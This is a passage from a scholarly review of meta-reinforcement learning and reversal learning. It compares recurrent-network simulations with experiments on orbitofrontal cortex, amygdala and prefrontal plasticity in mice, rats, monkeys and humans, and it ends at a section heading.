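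The simulation shows that a prediction error can supply the information that the fast process needs. A network with this input also behaved much like the original on the other tasks. The experiment cannot establish whether dopamine plays this role in rats, because rapid changes in synapses would shift the rats' choices in the same direction. Separating the two explanations requires blocking changes in synapses while the animal continues to learn, as later experiments in mice did.

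### Rolls's claim about model-free learning

The two-target simulation tests the claim by Rolls and colleagues that model-free learning is too slow for one-trial reversal. The outer loop was slow, taking 100,000 blocks to train the network. But after training, a single outcome reversed the network's reward prediction for a target it had not seen since the swap, without any change in weights. The claim therefore holds for gradual value updating but does not rule out a fast process produced by model-free training.

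The fast process uses the fact that the two targets trade places, so it is not itself model-free in the relevant sense. Rolls and colleagues would therefore credit the reversal to a model of the task, but nobody gave the simulated network one. It learned the equivalent from prediction errors over a long series of swaps. Rolls can still hold that fast reversal depends on knowledge of the task, but the simulation shows that a slow, model-free signal can be the source of that knowledge.

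Bromberg-Martin and colleagues describe another way for gradually learned values to change all at once. Nakahara and colleagues' 2004 model learns a separate set of values for each kind of block and switches to the other set when a surprising outcome shows that the block has changed. This works only if the learner can tell the blocks apart, which the recurrent network learns to do in training.

None of the four simulations tests every part of one-trial reversal. The two-target task involves no choice between targets, and in the version of Harlow's task the rewarded photograph stays the same until the pair changes. Wang and Kurth-Nelson did not train a network on the button-pressing task that Rolls and colleagues gave to people. A network that gets the values right after one failure could probably also learn to use them to choose, but these simulations did not test this.

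The simulations also do not show whether the orbitofrontal cortex works this way, because most of them use one undivided network and most of the animal data come from circuits that involve the dorsal prefrontal cortex. Wang and Kurth-Nelson aimed only for qualitative agreement and did not tune their networks to match the size of the effects in animals.

The dopamine recordings are hard to reconcile with Rolls's division of labour, in which dopamine serves the slow formation of habits, because dopamine neurons in Bromberg-Martin's monkeys responded to an inferred value after a single trial. Rolls and Deco suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex computes the error and sends it to the dopamine system, which could explain this response. Wang and Kurth-Nelson also trace the inferred part of the signal to the prefrontal cortex. They predict that inactivating that region or the connected parts of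 the striatum would make the inferred part disappear, a result that would fit both accounts.

The accounts differ more clearly on how an animal acquires the skill. Wang and Kurth-Nelson predict that disrupting brief dopamine signals during early training would impair the development of model-based behaviour in tasks such as Harlow's. If dopamine only built habits, a monkey should still be able to acquire a learning set despite the same disruption.

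## Blocking plasticity and silencing activity in mouse orbitofrontal cortex

If the prefrontal cortex works like Wang and Kurth-Nelson's networks, an animal needs lasting changes in its synapses to acquire a fast way of learning, but not to use it afterwards. Simulations cannot test this prediction. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, tested it in mice by blocking such changes in the orbitofrontal cortex, either during training or after it.

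### The task and the comparison networks

Each mouse faced two water spouts with its head held still. A light came on for 2 or 2.5 seconds, during which the mouse had to avoid licking. After a tone, it chose a spout by licking left or right. On every trial, a computer could load a drop of water at either spout. The probability of loading was 60% at one spout and 10% at the other in some blocks, and 52.5% and 17.5% in the rest. The better side changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials.

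As in the monkey task of Tsutsui and colleagues, a loaded drop stayed at its spout until the mouse collected it, so the longer the mouse left a spout alone, the more likely it was to hold water. In a 52.5/17.5 block, a mouse that has just licked the better spout three times in a row has a 54% chance of finding water at the other one. If it switches for one lick after every three at the better spout, it gets water on 59% of trials, compared with 52.5% if it never leaves. In a 60/10 block, it should switch after eight licks at the better spout, and the gain is smaller, from 60% to 63% of trials.

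This task does not require one-trial reversal, because even the better spout is often empty. Suppose a mouse has stayed at one spout and starts with a 5% probability that the sides have changed, as in the earlier calculation for monkeys. A change would then become more likely than not only after four to six empty licks in a row, depending on the blocks. Hattori and colleagues also postponed each change until the mouse had chosen the better side on at least half of the last 60 trials. This gave slow learners extra time and may have made the differences between mice look smaller.

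To measure what the mice had learned, Hattori and colleagues fitted an equation to the choices in each session:

ln[P_L / (1 − P_L)] = Σ b_i R_i + Σ c_i C_i + d

Here P_L is the probability of choosing left, and the sums cover the last five trials. R_i is +1 if the mouse got water on the left i trials ago, −1 if it got water on the right, and 0 if it got none. C_i is +1 if the mouse chose left on that trial and −1 if it chose right. The weights b_i measure the influence of past rewards. The weights c_i are positive if the mouse tends to repeat its choices and negative if it tends to alternate, and d is a fixed preference for one side. Over weeks of training, the influence of past rewards grew, and the mice chose the better side more often.

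For comparison, Hattori and colleagues trained five recurrent networks on the same task with the actor-critic method described earlier. Each had 100 units without the gates of an LSTM. A network received its last choice and the result on only one of the four or five time steps in a trial, so it had to keep this information in its recurrent activity. Training lasted 300 sessions of 500 trials, and the weights changed only at the end of each session. The trained networks also followed recent rewards, and within a session they could do so only through their activity.

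Hattori and colleagues call the improvement across sessions meta-learning. It is narrower than the meta-learning in most of Wang and Kurth-Nelson's simulations, because the mice had the same two spouts and the same few reward probabilities throughout. Nobody tested whether the mice's faster learning carried over to a new problem.

### Blocking the strengthening of synapses

CaMKII is an enzyme that synapses need for lasting strengthening. Hattori and colleagues used a virus to make orbitofrontal neurons produce a CaMKII inhibitor that works only under blue light. The inhibitor prevents new strengthening but leaves existing connections intact. In slices of brain tissue, stimulation normally enlarged dendritic spines, the small outgrowths where neurons receive many of their connections, but not under blue light.

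The first experiment compared five mice that had the inhibitor with five littermates that did not. Both groups received blue light in the orbitofrontal cortex for three seconds after every choice, over 30 sessions, and the trainer did not know which mice had the inhibitor. The groups performed similarly for the first five days. After that, the mice with the inhibitor chose the better side less often and made less use of past rewards. The way they used rewards also took longer to stabilize, and they still performed worse in the last ten days.

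In the second experiment, five other mice with the inhibitor learned the task without the blue light reaching their orbitofrontal cortex. They trained for at least 17 days, until their use of past choices and rewards had been stable for a week. Hattori and colleagues then activated the inhibitor on alternate days, for ten days in all. The mice did equally well with and without the activation, and past rewards influenced their choices to the same degree.

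These results match the prediction. At least for this task, they also count against Rolls's earlier idea that fast reversal comes from very fast associative learning. If expert mice had relied on rapid strengthening of synapses, the inhibitor should have slowed their reversals.

The first experiment delayed learning but did not prevent it. The inhibitor may not have blocked every change, or other brain areas may have contributed to the learning. The second explanation fits the theory, whose network extends well beyond the orbitofrontal cortex. Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, found systematic changes in medial prefrontal activity as rats learned how food sources ran out and refilled.

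The second experiment is less conclusive, because the inhibitor blocks only one kind of plasticity in one area. Hattori and colleagues point out that it does not block short-term changes in how much transmitter a synapse releases. Deco and Rolls's circuit uses such a change to select the new rule, so a brain that worked like their circuit would give the same result. Synapses in the striatum could also still change, so an expert mouse might have stored the values of the two spouts there, trial by trial, with dopamine adjusting the connections as in the standard account. A stricter test would block plasticity in the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex together.

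The two experiments show that learning to use rewards well depends partly on orbitofrontal synapses. Because neither interfered with dopamine, they do not show that reward prediction errors train those synapses, and that is the part of the theory that challenges Rolls's division between habit and emotion.

### Silencing the area on single trials

If expert mice learn through activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, silencing that activity should disrupt their choices. Hattori and colleagues tested this in other mice by using red light to excite inhibitory neurons there, which suppressed the cells around them. They silenced the cortex on about 13% of trials, chosen at random. The silencing began half a second after a choice and lasted 6.5 to 9 seconds, until the tone for the next choice.

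Past rewards then had almost no influence on the next choice. Each mouse instead fell back on a preference for one side, which drifted slowly over days, and its choices did not become more random. Silencing only one hemisphere had a similar effect, and the preferred side did not depend on which hemisphere was silenced, so the light was not simply pushing the mice in one direction. Red light had no such effect in mice without the light-sensitive protein.

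When Hattori and colleagues silenced 30% of a trained network's units just before a choice, the network also relied less on its past choices and rewards.

On the trials after the silencing, the influence of past rewards largely returned. If the mice had remembered those rewards only through continuing activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, several seconds of silence should have erased the memory, and they would have had to rebuild it from new rewards. The memory must have survived, perhaps in the activity of other areas or in synapses. The network simulation does not help decide between these possibilities, because 70% of the units remained active and could have preserved the information. Hattori and colleagues think that other regions help to maintain values. The orbitofrontal cortex may therefore be one part of the fast learning process. This is a weaker claim than their conclusion that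 both kinds of learning coexist within it.

### How value signals changed with training

To see what training changed, Hattori and colleagues implanted a small lens in the orbitofrontal cortex of seven mice and imaged neurons that glow when active. They followed 14 groups of neurons for an average of 28 sessions each.

Hattori and colleagues estimated the value of each spout by fitting a version of the gradual update rule to the mouse's choices. It had separate learning rates for rewards and failures, and the value of the unchosen spout decayed towards zero. The rule fitted the mice well, although it includes no inference that one spout has improved because the other has worsened. What they call fast learning is therefore close to ordinary gradual updating, at a speed suited to blocks of 60 to 80 trials. The worked example with a single memory unit showed that a network's activity can carry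 out this kind of updating. But the experiment does not show whether mice can infer a reversal from one failure.

Hattori and colleagues then tested how accurately they could read three quantities from the neurons. Values and brain activity both drift during a session and can appear related by chance, so the team compared trial-to-trial changes in each. The table shows how the signals just after a choice changed over training.

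| Quantity | Meaning | Networks | Mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left value minus right value | Which spout is better, and by how much | Grew | No significant change |
| Left value plus right value | How good the present situation is overall | Grew | Grew |
| Value of the spout just chosen | The value that the latest result has updated | Grew | Grew |

The neurons' coding of all three quantities also became more stable. Early in training, a neuron that contributed strongly to a value signal in one session might contribute little a few days later, but these shifts became smaller with practice. Mice also tended to use past rewards similarly in sessions with similar patterns of value coding.

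The review *Orbitofrontal-sensory cortical interactions in learning and adaptive decision-making* reports that activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex falls as learners become expert. This is compatible with stronger value signals, because the neurons can fire less overall and still distinguish values more accurately.

The imaging does not show that plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex caused the signals to grow. The best evidence would come from tracking those signals over time in mice whose plasticity was blocked. Hattori and colleagues recorded from only one such mouse and one control, after 30 sessions, mainly to check that the treatment had not damaged the neurons. Value coding was similar in both. The treated mouse may have caught up by then, or its slower learning may have had another cause, but two animals are too few to tell.

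The difference between left and right values should determine the choice, yet its signal did not grow in mice as they came to rely more on rewards. Hattori and colleagues suggest that the strength of this signal did not limit the mice. Another possibility is that the comparison between the spouts happens mainly in other brain areas.

The networks also learned to return to a neglected spout, where water might be waiting, while the mice showed no tendency to alternate. This is surprising because the mice had earlier spent about two weeks on a task that gave water only when they switched sides. They gave up a strategy that could have brought them about 12% more water in the 52.5/17.5 blocks. Hattori and colleagues suggest that the mice were learning to pick the better side rather than to collect as much water as possible. If so, the process that trains their synapses optimises something slightly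 different from the networks' outer loop. But the mice also had far less practice than the networks, and might eventually have discovered the better strategy.

### Separating learning from choice in rats

The silencing experiment suggests that mice need the orbitofrontal cortex to choose according to past rewards. However, *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and Brody, 2022) reports evidence that in rats the area mainly helps to update values after an outcome. The mouse task cannot easily separate choice from learning, because a mouse learns about the same spout it chooses.

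Miller and colleagues used a two-step task. A rat first chose between two ports by poking its nose into one. Each choice led to one outcome port 80% of the time and to another 20% of the time, and these probabilities never changed. A light then showed which outcome port was open, and the rat had to go there. One outcome port gave water on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these reward probabilities swapped at unpredictable times. The rats therefore chose between the first two ports but learned about the outcome ports.

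A rat can combine what it learns with its knowledge of the task by calculating

Q(c) = Σ P(o|c) V(o)

where V(o) is the learned value of outcome port o and P(o|c) is the probability that choice c leads there. If the outcome ports have values of 0.8 and 0.2, the two choices are worth 0.68 and 0.32. A rat that plans in this way responds differently to a reward depending on how it got there. If a choice leads to its less likely outcome port and that port pays, the rat should make the other choice next time. The rats in the experiment behaved like this, and adding model-free learning to the description of their choices did not improve it.

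Miller and colleagues recorded 477 units (single neurons and small clusters) in six rats. When the rats entered the outcome port, the firing of 36% of the units varied with that port's value. At most 7% of units varied with the difference in value between the two choices, and at most 13% with the value of the choice the rat had made. The analysis accounted for correlations between these quantities.

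They then silenced the orbitofrontal cortex with light in nine rats. Silencing from when a rat reached the outcome port until it finished drinking made its next choice less consistent with planning. Silencing from the end of drinking until the next choice had no detectable effect.

The details of the first effect suggest what the area contributes. The latest outcome still influenced the next choice normally, but the two outcomes before it had less influence than usual. Miller and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a model by weakening the old value of the outcome port when it was updated. Suppose that past visits have left a port with a value of either 0.9 or 0.1, and that the update gives the old value and the new result equal weight. After an unrewarded visit, the new value is 0.45 or 0.05, a difference of 0.40. If silencing reduces the weight on the old value to 30% of normal and the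 average reward of 0.5 fills the gap, the new values are 0.31 and 0.19, a difference of 0.12. A reward on the latest visit would raise the value by 0.5 with or without silencing.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the orbitofrontal cortex supplies information about expected reward to a learning process elsewhere in the brain. In the published peer review, one reviewer objected that the weak signals about choices were still statistically significant, and that the simplest conclusion was that the area supports both learning and choice. Miller and colleagues replied that they too had expected to find both roles. They softened their claims but kept "not choice" in the title.

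### Whether the mouse and rat results agree

Part of the apparent conflict comes from the word "learning", which means updating values from one trial to the next (the inner loop) in the rat experiment and improving over weeks (the outer loop) in the mouse experiment with the CaMKII inhibitor. Both silencing experiments show that orbitofrontal activity contributes to the inner loop, but the rat experiment did not test what the area's synapses do during training.

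The results for silencing at different times are harder to reconcile.

| Animal | Period of silencing | Influence of past rewards on the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | From 0.5 seconds into the interval after a choice until the tone for the next | Almost none |
| Mouse | Only the last 2 to 2.5 seconds before the tone | Weaker |
| Rat | From arrival at the outcome port to the end of drinking | Weaker |
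| Rat | From the end of drinking until the next choice | No detectable change |

The mice seem to have kept the right values but failed to use them while the orbitofrontal cortex was silent. The longest silencing began soon after the outcome, so it could have disturbed the update, as in rats. But silencing only the last two seconds or so, at least five seconds after the mouse had licked, also weakened the influence of past rewards. The quick recovery on later trials also points away from a faulty update, because each new value builds on the last and an error in one update should affect several later choices.

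Miller and colleagues suggest that such differences might arise because the orbitofrontal cortex helps an animal revise its strategy whenever new information requires it. This could happen just after the outcome in one task and just before the choice in another. Mice might do some of this revising while they wait for the tone. The idea would reconcile the two results, but it could fit almost any timing, and neither experiment tested it.

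Species may matter too. Miller and colleagues cite one experiment in which disrupting the orbitofrontal cortex changed mice's choices between drinks, and others in which silencing it left rats' established choices between flavours intact. The two experiments here show the same split between mice and rats, although their tasks also differ.

The two groups also disagree about where fast learning takes place, which matters more for the theory. If the process that Miller and colleagues place outside the orbitofrontal cortex works through activity in the striatum and thalamus, it would still belong to Wang and Kurth-Nelson's network. If it works through rapid changes in synapses, a possibility neither experiment can exclude, the fast learning would not be an inner loop.

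The mouse results are also hard to reconcile with findings in primates. According to *Persistent representation of a prior schema in the orbitofrontal cortex facilitates learning*, the orbitofrontal cortex matters most for an animal's first reversals and for reversals after a long stable period. When rewards change quickly, animals can track the best option without it. The expert mice had been through many reversals, yet silencing the area had a large effect. *Distinct roles of monkey OFC-subcortical pathways in adaptive behavior* reports that temporarily silencing areas 11 and 13 in macaques had no significant effect on simple reversal, although it impaired the harder reversal among five pictures. This makes it less likely that the effect in mice was large only because sudden silencing is more disruptive than permanent damage, which gives other areas time to take over.

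The location of the silenced tissue could explain the difference. Both rodent experiments targeted the lateral orbitofrontal cortex. Miller and colleagues note that in rodents this region may share features with primate area 12, the critical area in Rolls's account, as well as with areas 11 and 13. The mouse results may therefore be more relevant to his account than we would expect from monkeys without areas 11 and 13, which reverse normally. However, if Rolls is right that rodents have little of the orbitofrontal cortex found in primates, we can infer little from either rodent experiment about reversal in primates.

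## Rodents whose past training changes how they update value

In Hattori and colleagues' experiments, all the mice that learned normally had practised with changing rewards, so the experiments did not test whether they would have learned differently with stable ones. Lee, Hennig and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of rapid value inference through meta-reinforcement learning*, compared mice that knew only fixed outcomes with mice that had been through repeated reversals. The researchers studied the basolateral amygdala, part of a small structure deep in the temporal lobe. Wang and Kurth-Nelson's theory does not include this region.

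### Fixed and reversing outcomes

On each trial, a mouse with its head held still smelled one of two odours for 1.5 seconds and then got either a drop of sweetened water or nothing. It had no choice to make, because licking did not affect whether the water came. Mice lick when they expect water, so licking during the odour served as the measure of value.

In the stable task, one odour always brought water and the other never did. In the reversing task, the outcomes swapped halfway through each session of 200 trials. Each new session began with the outcomes that had ended the last one, so remembering them helped the mice. Before the reversing task, the mice did at least three days of the stable task and three days with the outcomes swapped. They became experts after twelve days of the reversing task, by which time they had seen only about 13 reversals, compared with about 1,250 for the monkeys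 of Bromberg-Martin and colleagues.

The table gives time constants, which are the number of trials it took licking to cover 63% of the distance to its new level.

| Change in licking | Before practice with reversals | After practice with reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Rise for an odour that brings water | 80.5 trials | 2.4 trials |
| Fall for an odour that brings nothing | 52.3 trials | 8.1 trials |

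In the gradual update rule, the falls correspond to learning rates of about 0.02 before practice and 0.12 after it, and the rises to rates of about 0.01 and 0.34. The falls make the fairer comparison because both of their rates come from reversals. The 0.01 rate for rises comes from the first day of training, when the mice still had to learn that an odour could predict water at all.

The practised mice also forgot faster. At the end of a session they told the two odours apart, but a day later they licked for both on the first trials. A five-minute pause within a session had the same effect. Mice on the stable task still distinguished the odours after eight days. Dopamine release in the ventral striatum differed between the tasks in the same way after a five-minute pause.

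Lee and colleagues suggest that practised mice hold the current values in neural activity, which fades, while mice on the stable task store them in synapses. Another possible cause of the forgetting is that a mouse that has learned that outcomes swap has reason to be less certain of the current values after a long gap, wherever its brain stores them. When unsure, it loses little by licking for both odours.

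A version of the task with three odours rules out a general weakness of memory. Two odours had fixed outcomes, while the third odour's outcome kept changing. After a day's break, the same mice remembered the fixed outcomes but forgot the changing one. They must also have retained the skill of reversing, since practised mice soon stopped licking for the wrong odour in each new session.

### Blocking plasticity in the amygdala

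To test whether the mice needed changes in amygdala synapses, Lee and colleagues injected KN-93 into the basolateral amygdala an hour before a session. The drug inhibits CaMKII, the enzyme that Hattori and colleagues had blocked with light in the orbitofrontal cortex. On the first day of the stable task, eight mice given KN-93 distinguished the odours less well than eleven given saline. In seven mice that were expert at the reversing task, the drug had no detectable effect.

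Lee and colleagues tested one explanation, that the amygdala stops contributing to the task once reversals become routine. They used light to silence its excitatory neurons for three seconds from the start of the odour, on 15% of trials. Silencing made five mice lick more for the unrewarded odour in both tasks, so even expert mice still used the amygdala.

Synapses in the orbitofrontal cortex or the striatum could still change from trial to trial, and the amygdala could depend on the result. Silencing the amygdala would then impair the mice, but blocking its plasticity would not. The drug experiment also compared the first learning of an odour with a well-practised reversal. Testing the drug during a mouse's first reversal would have given a closer comparison with the practised one.

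The mice received no drug during the twelve days in which they became fast, so the experiment also doesn't show where the slow learning happens. The evidence that particular synapses help an animal acquire a fast way of learning therefore still comes from Hattori and colleagues' experiment in the orbitofrontal cortex.

### Networks whose weights keep changing

Wang and Kurth-Nelson froze their networks' weights before testing them, but an animal's synapses can change at any time. Lee and colleagues therefore trained networks whose weights changed at every time step. Each network had 20 gated recurrent units, which are simpler relatives of LSTM units. It received the odour and the outcome as inputs and learned from prediction errors to estimate value.

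In the reversing task, the outcomes swapped every 50 trials. The networks relearned slowly after the first swaps but abruptly became fast within 900 trials. To see what had changed, Lee and colleagues set the learning rate of the weights to zero. An untrained network could then learn nothing about the odours in the stable task, but a network that was expert at reversals still reversed normally. The same learning rule had first stored values in the weights and later produced a network that could update those values through its activity.

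Between trials, an expert network's activity depended on which odour currently brought water. During a long pause, the activity drifted away from the pattern for the current block, and the network began to distinguish the two odours less reliably. The further the activity had drifted, the more the difference between the odours' values changed. Networks trained on the stable task kept the odours' values through the same pause. These results reproduce the forgetting seen in mice, but they cannot show that a similar drift in activity causes it there.

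Whether a network made this transition depended on how many past time steps the learning rule used to compute each weight change. Most simulations used 720 steps, or about 100 trials. With 90 steps, or about 12 trials, the networks never became fast.

This is probably because a short window usually contains trials from only one block. The rule can reduce errors by fitting the weights to that block and refitting them after the next swap. A window of 100 trials contains both blocks, and the same odour has opposite outcomes in the two. No fixed value for the odour fits both, so the network can do well only if its activity tracks the current block. Wang and Kurth-Nelson's networks needed a series of different tasks for much the same reason.

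The long window makes the model harder to translate into biology, because a brain using this rule would have to relate each error to activity across 100 trials, or about 17 minutes at the pace of the mouse experiment. The window also helps explain why the networks needed so few trials, since each trial contributed to hundreds of weight changes. Lee and colleagues propose that different brain areas may use the same rule with windows of different lengths, which would give some areas stable memories and others fast updating.

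### Silencing the amygdala before the odour

If neural activity carries the current state of the task from one trial to the next, some neurons should reflect that state during the pauses between trials. Lee and colleagues looked for such neurons using the three-odour task, in which the changing odour switched between bringing water and bringing nothing every 60 trials. In the basolateral amygdala, 35% of the recorded units distinguished the two fixed odours. In 13%, the response to the changing odour depended on whether it currently brought water, and 8% showed both properties.

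During the last four seconds before an odour, 5.7% of units, including some from these groups, fired at different rates in the two kinds of block. In the amygdala as a whole, the firing of such units predicted how much the mouse would lick for the odour whose outcome varied, even among trials from blocks of the same kind. For most of these units, firing between trials changed mainly after that odour, whereas a simple signal of how much water had come recently should have responded to the outcomes of all three odours.

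These neurons resemble the rule neurons that Rolls and Grabenhorst expected to find in the orbitofrontal cortex, but the resemblance is incomplete because only one odour changed its outcome in this task. A neuron that held that odour's current value between trials would look the same as one that held a rule linking two odours.

On 15% of trials, Lee and colleagues then silenced the amygdala for three seconds during the pause before an odour. This didn't change licking in mice on the stable task, but it made mice on the reversing task lick more for the unrewarded odour, so they distinguished the two odours less well.

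| Treatment of the amygdala | Stable task | Reversing task, expert mice |
|---|---|---|
| Drug that blocks plasticity | Impaired on the first day | No detectable effect |
| Silencing during the odour | Impaired | Impaired |
| Silencing before the odour | No detectable effect | Impaired |

The last row is the best evidence that practised mice depend on activity that continues between trials. If they had read the odour's value directly from synapses when the odour arrived, silencing that activity beforehand should have done no more harm than it did in the stable task. The result does not show where the signal starts. Lee and colleagues say that the amygdala may compute it or may receive it from the orbitofrontal cortex or the hippocampus.

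### Inferring the value of the other odour

Because a high learning rate could also explain the mice's speed, Lee and colleagues tested how the mice responded to an odour they had not smelled since the reversal. They presented only the other odour for 5, 10 or 20 trials after the reversal, then gave the missing one. Six expert mice had already changed both how much they licked for it and their dopamine response to it. Mice going through their first reversal showed no such change.

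The mice's inferences depended on the relation they had learned between the odours. Besides the mice whose odours swapped outcomes, Lee and colleagues trained a second group whose odours gained and lost their water together, and a third in which only one odour changed within a session. When one odour stopped bringing water, the first group licked more for the other odour, the second licked less, and the third hardly changed. A drop in motivation after many trials without water might explain why the second group licked less, but it cannot explain why the first licked more. The unusual run of a single odour cannot explain that increase either, since all three groups had one.

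The result shows that mice can learn how outcomes are related and use the relation to revise a value without direct experience. Hattori and colleagues had not tested this, because their task did not require such inference. Wang and colleagues had found something similar in networks trained on linked arms.

Even so, the mice did not show one-trial reversal. In this task a single missing drop proves that the outcomes have swapped, so a learner that fully trusted the rule would revise both values immediately. The earliest test came after five trials, and the inferred change was larger after 20. This fits the gradual fall in licking for the formerly good odour, which has a time constant of 8.1 trials and so is 46% complete after 5 trials, 71% after 10 and 92% after 20. If the same gradually changing belief controls both values, the inferred value should lag in the same way.

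Licking may understate how fast the belief changed, since a mouse loses almost nothing by licking unnecessarily. That could be why licking fell more slowly than it rose. A task with a penalty for licking at the wrong odour, like the salty water given to Rolls's macaques, would be a stricter test. The experimenters would also have to present the untried odour straight after the first surprise.

Rolls and colleagues' statement that rodents are not known to reverse by rule in one trial therefore still stands, but the difference between species now looks more like one of speed. Mice can change their response to one stimulus because of what happened with another, even when the stimuli are smells. The macaques in the 1996 odour experiment needed an average of 75 trials to reach 85% correct, while the mice's licking, with a time constant of 8.1 trials, completes 85% of its change in about 15 trials.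 These measures are not equivalent, but the difference in trials is large enough to cast doubt on the suggestion that links between smell and taste have to change slowly.

### The amygdala and a theory of prefrontal cortex

Rolls gives the amygdala a small part in fast reversal. In *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, Rolls writes that the amygdala cannot carry out one-trial, rule-based reversal of visual stimuli, and that its neurons do not quickly reverse their responses to the sight of food. In *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, Rolls writes that the orbitofrontal cortex is more important than the amygdala in humans. Damage to the human amygdala has much subtler effects on emotional experience than damage to the orbitofrontal cortex.

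*Complexity and Competition in Appetitive and Aversive Neural Circuits* reviews other recordings from monkeys, which licked before a reward and blinked before a puff of air. After a reversal, neurons in both the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex started to change their responses within a few trials, at about the same pace as the monkeys' behaviour. These recordings contradict Rolls's view that amygdala neurons do not reverse quickly. But because the change took more than one trial, they do not show that amygdala neurons follow a rule.

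How fast amygdala neurons reverse may depend on the animal's experience. In *Population coding of valence in the basolateral amygdala*, six mice that had learned fixed associations took up to 50 trials to adjust to a reversal, and amygdala activity changed along with their behaviour. Lee's mice were about as slow before practice. An experimenter who recorded only from such animals would conclude that the amygdala learns slowly.

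*Contrasting Roles for Orbitofrontal Cortex and Amygdala in Credit Assignment and Learning* notes that lesion experiments have led researchers to question whether monkeys need the amygdala for object reversal. As with the orbitofrontal cortex, suddenly silencing the amygdala may have a larger effect than permanently damaging it.

These results give Wang and Kurth-Nelson more reason to enlarge their network than to give up the theory. The network already included parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus. In *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit*, researchers recorded from the whole brains of macaques and then disrupted particular areas with ultrasound. Activity in the thalamus and the dorsomedial frontal cortex, towards the top of the frontal lobe's inner surface, followed changes in the latent state around the time of choice. Hippocampal activity continually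 tracked the probability of a reversal. Disrupting each of the three areas impaired reversal in a different way.

The theory's central idea allows the fast process to occur outside the prefrontal cortex. But the theory explains less about the prefrontal cortex in particular if many other areas also contribute. If the process can arise wherever there are recurrent connections, prediction errors and changing tasks, something else must explain why damage to one area matters more than damage to another.

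### Rats that learn how food runs out

Recordings over many days can show how training alters the prefrontal cortex's own activity. *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* describes such changes in four rats that learned a rule about when food runs out. The rats ran through a maze with three patches, each with two feeding ports. Every port had a basic reward probability of 20, 50 or 80%. Each time a rat returned to a port without having left the patch, the port's current probability was only 0.8 of what it had been on the previous visit:

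p(n) = p(0) × 0.8ⁿ

Here n is the number of earlier visits to that port during the current stay. A port that starts at 80% therefore falls to 64%, then 51%, then 41%. As soon as the rat visited another patch, the ports in the old patch returned to their basic probabilities.

This is rule learning, not reversal, because the basic probabilities stayed the same for a whole session and the good and bad ports never swapped places. The changes depended on the rat's own movements, so a rat that knew the rule could predict them without waiting for an unexpected failure.

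Before this phase, the rats had spent one or two weeks in the maze without depletion. Once depletion began, they at first stayed in a patch until rewards became scarce. Within a week they were leaving sooner, often straight after a reward. They also made single visits to a poorer patch before returning to the best one, which had refilled. A learner that repeats whatever was just rewarded would not behave this way.

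To measure how far the rats used the rule, Sun and colleagues fitted a model that estimates each port's basic probability from its successes and failures. A failure at a depleted port is weaker evidence that the port is poor, so the model counts it as

(1 − μ) / (1/d − μ)

of a full failure. Here μ is the current estimate of the basic probability, and d starts at 1 and shrinks by a fitted depletion factor at each return. With an estimate of 0.5 and a factor of 0.8, a failure on the second return counts as only 0.47. With a factor of 1, every failure counts in full, as in ordinary learning from recent rewards. The factor that best described the rats' choices was close to 1 on the first day and had fallen to nearly the true 0.8 by days five to seven.

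Sun and colleagues recorded 70 to 500 neurons at a time in the medial prefrontal cortex. From the neurons' firing they estimated the "switch value", which is the value of the best other patch minus the value of the present one. It rose as a patch ran down. On the first day, when a rat had returned to a patch but not yet reached the port, the estimated switch value was usually only a little lower than when the rat had last left that patch. After a few days it was much lower at that point, as if the activity had reset to the state for a full patch before the rat could confirm that the patch was full. The reset grew in three of the four rats, and in the fourth it was already strong on the first day.

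The response to rewards also changed in all four rats. Early in training, a reward on entering a patch lowered the switch value. Later, the switch value rose after the first visit even if that visit brought a reward, because the rat could expect the patch to run down.

The estimates of switch value came from the behavioural model, which changed as the rats learned, so some of the apparent neural change could have reflected changes in the model. Sun and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving out all trials with a change of patch when they fitted the estimates. They also grouped trials by how soon the rat would leave, without using the model's values, and again found a stronger reset late in training.

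The recordings therefore support one part of Wang and Kurth-Nelson's theory, that slow learning can alter how the next outcome changes prefrontal activity. They do not show what caused the alteration, since Sun and colleagues did not manipulate synapses or dopamine. They also do not show how the rats would respond if the best and worst patches were suddenly swapped.

### People who keep a learning rate for each place

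Simoens, Braem and colleagues (2025) report in *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* that people also store something about how to learn. Participants played a computer game in which they fished for crabs at six places around an island. At each place they dropped a cage, saw where the crabs appeared and could move the cage before the next drop. Their learning rate on each trial was the distance they moved the cage, as a fraction of its distance from the last crabs.

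The places differed in how much one sighting revealed. At two of them, the centre of the group of crabs varied widely from visit to visit, with a standard deviation of 18.75% of the screen's width, but individual sightings fell close to the centre, with a standard deviation of 6.25%. At the two places opposite, these figures were the other way round. The best learning rate after the first sighting is

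σ_centre² / (σ_centre² + σ_sighting²)

which is 0.9 at the first pair of places and 0.1 at the second. At the remaining two places both standard deviations were 12.5%, which gives 0.5.

Participants always had to make the first drop in the middle of the screen, and the resulting error was about equally large at the 0.9 and 0.1 places, so they could not use it to tell which kind of place they were in. Yet in both experiments, with 50 and 53 people, they moved the cage further after the first error at the places where a sighting was more informative. In the second experiment, this difference grew significantly over the session. People must have remembered from earlier visits how strongly to react. They also lowered their learning rates during each visit, but the rates levelled off at about 0.3, whereas an ideal learner's would have kept falling towards zero.

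Wang and Kurth-Nelson's network had to estimate volatility from recent outcomes each time, whereas the participants could recall the right setting as soon as they arrived in a place. A recurrent network could do the same if slow training linked each place to a suitable starting pattern of activity.

In the second experiment, Simoens and colleagues scanned participants' brains as each new place appeared on the screen, before the participants had seen any crabs there. In the central orbitofrontal cortex, patterns of activity became more alike for places that called for the same learning rate, more so in the second half of the session. In the visual areas at the back of the brain, the patterns mostly reflected where the place was.

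The orbitofrontal patterns may not represent learning rates. A reviewer pointed out that the learning rate always varied together with the scatter of the crabs and partly with the position of the place, so any of these could have shaped the patterns. Simoens and colleagues also found no significant link between how distinct people's orbitofrontal patterns were and how accurately they fished or how much they adjusted their learning rates to the place, although 49 people may be too few to detect one.

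## Reversal signals in monkey prefrontal cortex and in networks trained by imitation

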